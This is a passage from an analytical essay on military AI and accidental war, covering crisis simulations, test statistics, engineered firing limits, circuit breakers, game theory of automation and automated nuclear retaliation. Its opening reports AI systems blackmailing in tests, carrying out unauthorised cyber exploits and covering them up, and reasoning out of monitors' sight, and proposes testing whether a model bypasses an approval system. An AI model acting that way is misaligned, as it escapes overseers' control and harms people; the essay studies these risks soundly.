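In the crisis simulations, the model always has permission to do what it does. Payne's models play heads of government, while Touchent's and those of Jensen and colleagues give advice. Gemini's choice of all-out nuclear war was terrible, but its role allowed it. The accident rule does produce unauthorised escalation, but the program causes it at random, so it is not evidence about whether a model would exceed its authority.

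The simulations are more useful to a commander deciding whether to delegate authority. A patrol boat's software might hold fire in a calm test but shoot when a deadline approached, or respond differently to the same radar report. This inconsistency is a strong argument against letting a language model decide when to return fire, even if it would never disobey an order.

The blackmail tests come closer to unauthorised action, because the models did things nobody had asked them to do, although only in fiction. Lindsey reports real cases, in which Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These were not military systems, but an AI system could start a conflict by attacking another country's network without authorisation. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning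 without writing it down. Payne studied the models' motives by reading what they wrote, and a military that monitored its systems the same way could miss the most important part of their reasoning.

A more direct test, which none of these crisis studies included, would give a model control of a simulated patrol boat and order it to hold fire until an officer approved. The officer would then not answer while a Chinese boat approached at speed. Researchers could vary the deadline, the language and the wording of the order, and record whether the model waited, fired anyway or looked for a way around the approval system.

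## Testing and engineered limits

An engineer could wire the patrol boat's gun so that it fires only while an officer ashore holds down a switch. The boat's software then couldn't fire the gun without the officer, however it responded to a deadline and whichever language it reasoned in. Limits like this can have unforeseen faults, and testing before deployment can find the common ones. But neither the limits nor the testing gives much assurance about a rare crisis with a rival whose systems are secret.

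### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a navy tests the boat's software in 3,000 simulated encounters where it should hold fire, and it does so every time. This result wouldn't prove that the software is safe, because software that wrongly fired in an average of one in every 2,000 such encounters would still have a 22% chance of passing.

If the true failure rate is p, and no test's result depends on another's, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

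(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the navy can say with 95% confidence that the software fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 encounters like the ones it tested. If the navy's boats have 10,000 encounters a year, there could still be ten wrongful attacks a year, or none, and the tests can't show which.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

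The rule requires a very large number of test runs when failures have to be extremely rare. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. Showing that a system meets Saltini and Pan's suggested limit for accidental nuclear launch, one in 10 million per year, would take 30 million simulated years without a launch. A fast computer might be able to run that many, but only if somebody could write a realistic simulation of a year of nuclear command.

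### Why the real position is worse

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, and they rarely are. Writing 3,000 different naval encounters is a lot of work, so testers would probably write far fewer and vary the weather, speed and angle of approach. If the software handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so each extra version adds less evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this:

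equivalent independent tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each situation, and ρ measures how closely their results match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The correction is approximate, but the effect is large even when ρ is small.

| Make-up of the 3,000 clean tests | Equivalent independent tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Wrongful attacks in 10,000 encounters |
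|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unrelated situations | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 120 situations, 25 versions each, ρ = 0.1 | about 880 | about 1 in 290 | about 34 |
| 120 situations, 25 versions each, ρ = 1 | 120 | about 1 in 40 | about 250 |

A bigger problem is that crises are rare and unlike the tests. Kaur points out that a clean record in one set of conditions puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Suppose 100 of the navy's 10,000 encounters happen during a crisis, when a shot is most likely to start a war. If radios are jammed and Chinese crews behave in ways nobody has recorded, the software could fail in all 100 without contradicting any test result.

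The navy can't include the Chinese boat's software in its tests either, because that software is secret and may change next month. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that even if a military's systems do well in testing, it doesn't know what the enemy will do or how the two sides' systems might interact. In the flash-war model, whether the fighting grew depended on both sides' errors, and the navy can measure only its own. An enemy may also search for situations in which the navy's boat fails, whereas the 3/n rule assumes that encounters come up by chance.

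Testing is still worthwhile. Kaur argues against dismissing it and shows that about 300 clean tests are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 at the usual standard. For rarer faults, a cleverer test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Suppose a team of experts spends a month trying to trick the boat into firing, and would succeed 90% of the time if the software is unsafe but 10% of the time if it is acceptably safe. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely if the software is safe. Kaur calculates that passive testing would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that a fault occurs once in 2,000 trials rather than once in 1,000.

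Those success rates are invented, and the navy would have to measure its own. It could plant a known fault in a copy of the software and see how often the experts find it. It would also need to have the experts test software it had good reason to trust, because if they can trick every system, tricking this one is no evidence of a fault.

Tests should also include the people who use the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo about nuclear command systems, recommends testing AI together with its operators in conditions close to real use, such as when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also recommends simulated attacks on both the AI and the operators. These tests would catch some failures that thousands of software-only trials would miss, but each one takes a crew and several hours, so running them in such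 numbers is impractical.

### Three kinds of complexity

Software that advises a government on whether to fight is harder to test than a patrol boat. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) imagine such a system to work out how it could fail. One group of AI models monitors sensors around the world for departures from peacetime activity. Another looks for anything unusual in intelligence, news reports and intercepted messages. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a third group of models that recommends how to use force.

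Assaad and Williams identify three kinds of complexity that AI adds to decisions about war. The first, interactive and nonlinear complexity, arises because a system's parts depend on one another. An error in one part can spread to others, and its effects may be out of proportion to its size or appear far from where it began. In their example, a model learns an adversary's habits from peacetime data. Those habits change when the adversary starts preparing for war, so the model wrongly estimates where the adversary's forces are. The planning models then recommend an attack based on the wrong location, and the leader may become too confident that the attack would work. The combined system could fail in this way even if each part had passed its own tests.

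Software complexity here comes from models that learn statistical patterns instead of following rules that a person wrote. People often can't reconstruct how such a model produced its answer. If it suddenly rates war as likely, its users may be unable to tell whether the rating is a mistake or reflects evidence they missed.

Dynamic complexity concerns speed and scale. AI is changing faster than the rules that govern it, and it draws on more data than anyone could review. The data also arrive with different delays. A threat analysis might combine a satellite image from this morning, a radio message from a minute ago and a diplomat's report from last week, and so describe a situation that never existed.

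Assaad and Williams conclude that a realistic test of such a system may be impossible until a leader makes a real decision and experiences its consequences. That seems right for software that advises on going to war, since there are so few cases to test it on. But it is too pessimistic for the patrol boat. Boats often meet near disputed reefs, so engineers could replay recordings of hundreds of real encounters to see when the software would have fired.

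They also argue, more hopefully, that a system can be unpredictable only within the limits of its purpose and capabilities. Only the limit on capabilities is dependable. A navy might install a language model purely to write reports, but if the model has a network connection and can hack, it could still attack another country's computers. Removing the connection would prevent such an attack.

### Limits on place, time and connections

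The boat's engineers could make its gun shut off outside a marked area or after a set number of hours. The area limit would stop a boat that had drifted off course from firing on a fishing fleet, and the time limit would stop one that had lost contact from opening fire a week after a crisis had ended. The area limit fails if the boat's navigation system miscalculates its position, which an enemy can cause by broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals. It also doesn't prevent a mistaken attack inside the permitted area, which will include the disputed reef because the navy wants an armed boat where a clash is likely.

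Separating sensing from firing means keeping the software that identifies targets disconnected from the weapon. A misclassified steering fault then can't lead to a shot without a further step, and an intruder in the radar network can't reach the gun. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) proposed a similar measure for nuclear forces. They suggested air gaps, which physically disconnect a computer from other networks, so that AI agents could not spread from one system to another. The report also recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive components, including launch authority, where locks and codes already restrict what any machine could do.

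An air gap blocks signals, but people still carry information across it. An officer who copies target coordinates from one screen to another copies any mistake in them too. In about 2009, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers had no internet connection. It probably arrived on USB drives. Separation can also disappear gradually. A commander who finds the copying too slow may ask for a cable to link the systems. Even without such a request, AI may become part of core nuclear systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

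### Systems that admit uncertainty

A system can also show how uncertain its output is, or give no answer when a situation is too unlike its training data. If the patrol boat's software had displayed "ramming or steering fault, can't tell", the officer would have had a reason to wait. This helps only with errors that the system can flag as uncertain, and generative AI often presents false statements as confidently as true ones.

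A reported probability is useful only if somebody has checked the system's earlier estimates against events. When a system gives a 70% chance of rain, forecasters can look up how often it rained after past forecasts of 70%. Scharre notes that nobody could do this for a surprise nuclear attack, because nobody knows what one looks like and there is no record to compare with. The system might explain its estimate of the chance of an attack, but the explanation may not match how it reached the number.

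Someone also has to decide what happens when the system declines. The patrol boat can hold fire and wait for instructions, but a warship with a missile ten seconds away has no time to wait, so its designers would have to choose in advance between shooting at something unidentified and accepting the hit. If a system declines too often, its operators will probably find a way to switch the feature off.

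### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have automatic pauses called circuit breakers. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Since the flash crash of 2010, individual shares have had breakers as well. Trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. These pauses give people time to find out whether something has happened or whether they are only reacting to one another.

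A much shorter pause may have helped during the flash crash. Software at CME Group, which runs the exchange where the crash began, stopped trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. The company reported that the futures stopped falling at that moment and then recovered, while shares, which had no such pause, kept dropping steeply (CME Group, 2010). CME Group was promoting its own technology, and other things happened in those seconds, but the episode suggests that a pause of even a few seconds can break a chain of automatic reactions.

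Circuit breakers can also make a panic worse. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market in which traders know that a halt is coming. Some rush to sell so that they aren't stuck with falling shares during the halt, and their selling brings the halt closer. The researchers call this the magnet effect, and found that actual prices became more volatile as the market approached the threshold. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker with a tight threshold of 5%. It halted trading on two of its first four days and the government soon abolished it, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

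The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for war. An "escalation metric" would combine measures such as the growth in the number of combatants, the opening of new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks. Sensors would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center recognises that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying just below the threshold, and accepts that defenders might suffer some tactical defeats.

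A pause in fighting between two navies would be hard to enforce. A stock exchange can enforce a halt because every trade passes through its computers, but two navies share no such system. Each would have to build the pause into its own weapons, calculate the metric from incomplete information, and trust the other side to pause too. If only one of them stopped, the other could sink its ships. As Scharre puts it, in war there is "no rough way to call timeout". The magnet effect would probably carry over too, since a commander who expects a freeze in one minute has a good reason to fire now.

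But a one-sided pause is more useful than this suggests if the other side's system only responds to attacks, as in the flash-war model. If the American boats stop firing, the exchange ends after one more Chinese volley, because the Chinese boats then have no attacks to respond to. The Americans have to survive that volley, so the pause should cover attacks on other vessels but not guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A navy could adopt this rule immediately, without anyone else's agreement. The rule would fail against an enemy that had decided to attack, and a navy couldn't be sure whether it was facing one.

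### The case that AI could prevent a war

Optimists think better machines would make war by mistake less likely, and parts of their case are strong. Most of the nuclear false alarms described earlier came from crude equipment. AI that combined satellite, radar and other signals could detect a real launch sooner and avoid mistaking reflected sunlight for one. Scharre thinks several different views of the same event could help leaders verify a warning, and that better visibility would make a surprise attack harder to launch. More reliable information would also ease what nuclear planners call the always/never dilemma, the demand that weapons always work on a valid order and never without one.

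Scharre also suggests an AI system designed only to argue that an alarm is false. It might raise the possibility that somebody had loaded a training tape, as in 1979, or that the missile was a research rocket, as in 1995, when Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian one for a possible American attack. The system would produce an argument during a real attack too, so the argument alone would not be evidence that the alarm was false. Its value would be in listing things to check that frightened, tired people might not think of.

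None of this reduces the risk unless the AI has a separate source of information, as a human checker must, and somebody has time to check the result. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried more about AI that supports a rapid decision nobody can verify than about AI whose output people could verify without time pressure.

The person deciding must also be able to use the time that AI saves. Suppose missiles would land in 20 minutes and analysts need eight to interpret the warning. Software that did the work in two would give the leader six extra minutes, enough to telephone a radar station. But if commanders respond by making the deadline six minutes earlier, the leader gains nothing. Workshop participants similarly feared that AI analysis would encourage quicker decisions and speed up the conflict. The United States had no agreed way to compare AI with other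 means of gaining time, some of which might be safer. A government could gain hours without new software if it stopped planning to launch before incoming missiles landed.

Rivals must also feel no less secure than before. Software that tracks mobile missile launchers could expose a bluff or reassure a nervous government, but the country that owns the launchers may see it as preparation for a first strike. Scharre thinks American advances in drones and satellites are one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

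The optimists' case is weakest for software that predicts attacks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from indicators such as the stocks in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior officials. The system depended on reports from intelligence officers, who sent in worthless ones because they earned credit for reporting. A modern model would analyse such reports far better, but the data would still be invented. AI that helps people check a specific warning deserves support under these conditions, but AI that estimates how likely war is does not, because nobody could tell whether its estimates were any good.

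### Choices that engineers can't make

Scharre observes that people can follow an order to defend themselves without starting a war, even though nobody has spelled out what the order means. An engineer has to turn that order into numbers, such as how close a Chinese boat may come before an American boat's gun unlocks. If the distance is set at 50 metres, the American boat may be sunk before it can respond, while at 500 metres it may fire on a boat that is only passing. Tests can show how often each setting leads to a collision or a wrongful shot. They can't settle how many boats are worth losing to avoid one war, which is a political choice that a programmer will make if no minister does.

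Somebody also has to control the settings afterwards. The marked area around the reef and the pause after the first exchange are each set by a few lines in a file. A commander who can edit that file during a crisis can remove both in a minute, probably for reasons that seem good at the time. Assaad and Williams recommend that trained experts review such systems before use, decide in advance which changes should trigger a new review, and answer to an independent regulator like those for nuclear power. A reviewer could insist that two people approve any change, or that the settings stay fixed while a boat is at sea, but engineers can't give themselves the authority to refuse an admiral who wants the settings changed.

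States also cannot find out what limits a rival has installed. To a Chinese crew, an American boat with a locked gun looks the same as one with permission to fire. Workshop participants warned that states may assume the worst, for instance that an adversary has connected its early-warning system directly to its missiles. If China believes that American boats will shoot automatically, it has a reason to let its own boats shoot first, even if the American boats are designed to wait.

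## Why states automate despite the risk

A government that understands these dangers and has excellent technology might still let its patrol boats fire without approval because it fears losing to a faster enemy, losing contact with its own forces, or falling behind a rival. The companies that sell it software may encourage those fears.

### Speed and lost communications

A boat that fires half a second after detecting an attack will usually beat one that waits ten seconds for an officer ashore. Some military thinkers apply the same reasoning to headquarters. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American staff system as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model that is too slow for modern war. According to the report, AI cuts decision times from days to minutes by combining intelligence and recommending actions. A person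 can still make the decision, but once everyone else in a headquarters works in minutes, an officer who takes an hour to decide becomes the obvious delay to remove.

The argument that states need automation to respond quickly is strongest when a late response would be useless, such as when a missile is about to hit a ship. It is much weaker for a decision to go to war. If someone sinks an American drone boat, for example, the President usually loses little by waiting until morning to decide how to respond.

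Commanders also worry about losing contact with their forces. CSIS expects China to disrupt American decision networks with cyber attacks, electronic attacks and long-range strikes. An enemy can easily disarm a boat that needs remote approval to fire by jamming its radio link. A navy that expects jamming therefore has a good reason to give its boats standing permission to fire.

The same fear is greater for nuclear forces, because an enemy might try to kill the leaders who could order retaliation. Jacquelyn Schneider, who commented on the Chinese ship incident, has run wargames about a failing nuclear command system. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, players who feared a total breakdown often wanted algorithms to decide whether to launch a counterstrike, while others gave that authority to officers at missile sites. The games are deliberately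 short and stressful, so a government with months to think might choose differently. Players also rarely explained how such a system would work or whether anyone could install it before the crisis ended.

### Rivals and suppliers

Many leaders treat AI as a race. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", alongside similar ambitions from Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. It also cites estimates that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. In July 2026 the Pentagon created a single post to manage nearly all its drones, including almost all uncrewed vessels, partly to keep pace with adversaries (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts*,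 2026).

Officials who fear falling behind tend to resist limits of every kind, even though a country can lead in drones and still require a person to approve each attack. The United States declined to support a resolution on autonomous weapons because it wanted to keep its technological lead over China and Russia, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site.

Suppliers have a financial interest in more automation. In *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military, urges the Pentagon to rethink "the balance between human judgment and machine speed at every echelon". That may be good advice, but Scale AI would profit if the Pentagon took it.

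Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast the nuclear era, when governments led the development of weapons, with the present, when private companies drive AI and may give too little weight to national interests as they compete. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since private firms also built the bombers and missiles of the Cold War and lobbied for more of them. But companies now develop the most capable models mainly for civilian customers, so armed forces depend on technology they did not commission.

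The companies have also moved closer to the military. The Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI dropped bans on military use of their models, and that senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir joined a new US Army unit, Detachment 201. In September 2026 the Pentagon chose Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former politician Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of the future of warfare. Musk's company SpaceX and Luckey's company Anduril both sell to the military. Turse (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* that such appointments create conflicts of interest.

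Companies don't always have a commercial interest in removing people. They can sell screens for human approval as well as autonomous guns, and some AI companies still restrict military uses of their models. But a supplier rarely earns anything when a government decides to leave a task to people.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

These pressures are visible in the Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it and bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon had already requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three times its earlier spending, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

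Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. The Pentagon plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

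None of this is evidence that the Pentagon wants machines to start wars. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Drones that need a person's approval for every shot would fit that mission. Hegseth's complaint in his speech that war was changing faster than "the processes to support it" was mainly about how the Pentagon buys and fields weapons.

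The plan could still make human approval harder to maintain. If 1,000 boats each sent one request an hour to a team of 20 officers, each officer would have 72 seconds per request. Hiring more officers would reduce the savings that made the boats attractive. Hegseth also suggested testing weapons on battlefields where feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that this would cut out oversight the weapons badly need.

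### When automating always pays

Game theory can show how two well-informed governments might both automate and both regret it. Suppose countries A and B each choose between waiting for human approval before their boats fire and automating the decision. Higher numbers mean outcomes a government prefers, and A's number comes first.

| | B waits | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
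| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by waiting. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by waiting. A therefore automates regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. The two governments are again in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each ends up with 2 although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

Promises don't help, because if B convinced A that it would wait, A could automate and get four points. The two governments need enforcement that removes the incentive to automate. Automating gains a government one point whatever the other does, so the expected penalty has to exceed one point. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of catching a cheat, the penalty itself would have to exceed four points, the value of the best outcome in the table.

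No court can impose such a penalty on a nuclear power. The likeliest punishment is that the other country automates too. Suppose the two countries make this choice every year, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's. If A cheats, it gets 4 a year for the k years before B responds, and 2 a year after that. If both keep waiting, A gets 3 a year. Adding up the payoffs shows that waiting is better for A when

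dᵏ > 1/2

If d is 0.9, waiting is better for A even if B takes six years to respond. If d is 0.6, waiting is better only if B responds within one year. If d is 0.4, even a response after one year comes too late to make waiting better. A government that expects a war soon will care less about later years, so this kind of enforcement is weakest in a crisis.

### When each side would rather wait

Even if a country gains little by automating when its rival does not, perhaps because the risk of an accidental war outweighs the gain in speed, it is still badly exposed if it waits while its rival automates.

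| | B waits | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure B will wait, A also waits, because 3 is better than 2. If A is sure B will automate, A automates too, because 1 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each may settle for a hare if he doubts the other.

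If A thinks the chance that B waits is p, A can expect a payoff of 3p from waiting and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from automating. Waiting is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, so A needs to think B is more than 50% likely to wait.

In this game, neither government wants to automate alone, so neither is tempted to cheat and neither has to threaten the other. They do have to give each other believable reassurance, for example by explaining when their boats may open fire.

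Which game applies probably depends on the weapon. A navy that believes faster boats would win it the reef is in the first game. A government that wants automatic retaliation only because it fears a surprise attack is closer to the second. The two countries may also have different payoffs. If A has those of the first game and B has those of the second, A will automate however sincerely B reassures it, and B will then automate too.

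### The case for automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a rational leader might want to automate even nuclear weapons, although they consider it extremely dangerous and don't recommend it. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is partly a threat of suicide, so the other side may not believe it. A computer would carry out the threat regardless of retaliation, unless someone had programmed it to take retaliation into account. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to. If an automated threat works the same way, a country could get what it wants without firing a weapon.

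*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea on British participants with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the second version, that the system is on.

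| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Effect on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference (about 39% either way) | 9 percentage points lower |

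In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending, so the threat might harm Russia less in the long run than the researchers had expected.

The politicians' results are the most relevant to a real crisis and the most puzzling. Automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about what a computer would do, or found it easier to justify backing down to a computer. Each politician also saw both versions, which may have revealed what the researchers were comparing.

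Schwartz and Horowitz call the results "somewhat inconsistent", but even a modest effect could tempt a leader who wants to take Estonia. The experiment may also overstate how well such a threat would work, because participants knew that the system was on, whereas in reality NATO might suspect that Putin was bluffing.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind for retaliation. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, went on combat duty in 1985. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes it as "partially automatic" in an article about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected it.

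Once someone had activated Perimeter, its sensors looked for the radiation, tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

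Accounts of the human role differ. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who described the system publicly while it was still little known in the West, wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead (Blair, 1993). In a test in November 1984, the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart, and the first broadcast the launch order to the second. The accounts may be compatible if "automatically" refers to the stage after the officer in the bunker acted, when missiles could launch without help from local crews.

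The best argument for Perimeter is that it could make a false alarm less dangerous. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning would otherwise have had to choose between launching at once and perhaps never being able to retaliate. The leader could instead switch on Perimeter and wait. If the warning was false, as in 1983, no bombs would explode and nothing would launch. Yarynich saw the system as a buffer against hasty decisions based on unverified information, according to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki.

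This is a strong argument for Perimeter's design, which waited for physical evidence of nuclear explosions and for the loss of communications, and then involved a person. But the Russian system in the experiment would act on a warning alone. Perimeter also did little to deter an attack, because the Soviet government kept it secret. Its main benefit was to reassure Soviet leaders that they did not have to act immediately.

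The officer in Perimeter's bunker was also a limited safeguard, because he would have known little beyond what the system reported and would have had only minutes or hours to judge whether the leaders were dead. The United States addressed part of the same fear without automating any decision. It kept rockets that could broadcast a launch order in flight, but a person with authority had to give the order.

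Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave too little time to order retaliation. Hidden submarines weaken this argument, because they could still retaliate days after an attack on Washington if someone with authority survived to give the order.

### False alarms and no way to back down

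An automated threat is only as reliable as the sensors that trigger it. The warning system in the earlier calculation raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If such a system could launch by itself, leaving it on for a 30-day crisis would carry a 0.3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Over ten years, the chance would be about 31%.

Schwartz and Horowitz point to Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, whose automatic flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The software acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. A hacker could also trigger a nuclear system with false data, or disable it before a real attack.

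Even a system that never made a mistake could make nuclear war more likely. The chance of nuclear use is

P(nuclear use) = P(NATO intervenes) × P(launch if NATO intervenes)

Suppose an ordinary threat from Putin leaves a 50% chance that NATO intervenes, and a 10% chance that Putin launches if it does. The chance of nuclear use is then 5%. Now suppose automation reduces the chance of intervention to 41% but guarantees a launch if NATO intervenes. This uses the nine-point drop among the politicians as a rough guide. The chance of nuclear use rises to 41%. The automated threat would have to cut the chance of intervention to 5% to bring the chance of nuclear use back to 5%.

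These numbers are invented, apart from the nine points, and support among politicians isn't the same as the chance that NATO would act. But the calculation shows why an automated threat can succeed more often and still be far more dangerous. In the first study, more than 40% of the public supported defying the automated threat.

A leader could reduce the danger by keeping an off switch, but a rival who knew about it might again expect a bluff. There is a hint of this in the second study. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision, partly because a real system might have an override, the effect on willingness to back down could no longer be distinguished from chance. If two countries automate their threats without an off switch, neither can back down.

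Leaders have good reasons not to give up that much control, as Peter Singer argues. The Soviet case partly supports him, because Perimeter was originally planned as a fully automatic system but still relied on an officer when it was deployed. But it also shows that leaders will automate part of a nuclear decision if they are frightened enough of a surprise attack. Conventional weapons carry much lower stakes, so leaders will probably be less careful with them.

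### How education and engineering change the games

A leader who fully understands the first game will automate, so education helps only if leaders have misjudged the payoffs. For example, they may value automating alone at 4 because they count the advantage of speed but ignore the wars that their own boats might start. If they learned that it was worth only 2, they would prefer to wait whenever they thought their rival was more than 50% likely to wait too. As with training, though, neither government could be sure that its rival had learned the same thing.

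Technical improvements can make governments more or less likely to automate. Better backup communications and weapons that survive a first strike make waiting less dangerous. If, in the second game, they raise A's payoff for waiting alone from 0 to 0.5, A needs to be only 33% confident that B will wait, instead of 50%. More reliable automated weapons make automating more attractive. If fewer accidents add half a point to A's payoff for automating, whatever B does, A needs to be 75% confident that B will wait before it will wait too. Defenders of automation could reply that safer machines also make mutual automation less harmful. In the first game, an improvement of more than one point would make mutual automation better than mutual waiting, but nobody can yet test such systems well enough to know whether they have improved that much.

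Backup communications would not change A's choice in the first game. If B automates, they would raise A's payoff for waiting from 1 to 1.5, but A would still get 2 by automating. If B waits, A still gets 4 by automating. To change A's choice, someone has to make automating worse for A's government, which neither its engineers nor its training programme can do.

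## Command rules that limit what one order or system can do

Even if two navies automate, each can still limit what a single forged or mistaken order can make its own boats do. Nuclear-armed states have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, because a handful of people control enormous force. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, sorts their solutions into three types and suggests applying them to forces run by AI. Integrity of command ensures that weapons obey only genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one person or computer can use. Soundness of command tests whether anyone should carry out a genuine order.

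People along the chain of command can question a strange order, stall, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal, and Torges worries that automation will remove this safeguard. In the US Air Force's version of the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated. As a next step, a lead drone could take a general order, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and assign the targets itself. If machines replaced people all the way up the chain of command, whoever controlled the top computer would control everything below it. That could be a hacker, an officer planning a coup, or an AI system with its own aims.

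Human refusal is less dependable than this suggests, at least in nuclear forces. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls practising launches so often as a young missile officer that he could perform them by heart. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, the Air Force also screens its missile crews, partly to remove people who might not turn their keys when ordered. Commanders have already weakened this check through training and screening, and automation would remove it.

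### Launch codes, locks and two-person rules

An authentication code is meant to show that an order is genuine. On an American missile submarine, the crew compares a code in the launch message with a sealed copy on board, which nobody may handle alone. The two must match exactly, which stops a forger who lacks the code. But the military holds the codes, not the President, so a match shows only that the message came from someone with access to them. The sender may also have made a mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, accidentally re-sent a practice launch order as a real one.

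The permissive action link, the best-known type of electronic lock, keeps a weapon or launcher unusable until someone enters a combination that the crew doesn't have. This prevents a crew or a thief from firing the weapon on their own initiative. It doesn't stop someone who has the combination, because it accepts the right code from any sender.

For years the US Navy kept such locks off its missile submarines, arguing that they were redundant because a launch already needed so many people. In 1997 it moved the captain's launch key into a safe that the crew can open only with a combination derived from the launch message, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide*. The team ashore that sets the combination works in two groups, and each group knows only half of it. If the safe opens, the captain also has a second sign that the order is real, because the combination and the authentication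 code come from separate organisations by separate routes.

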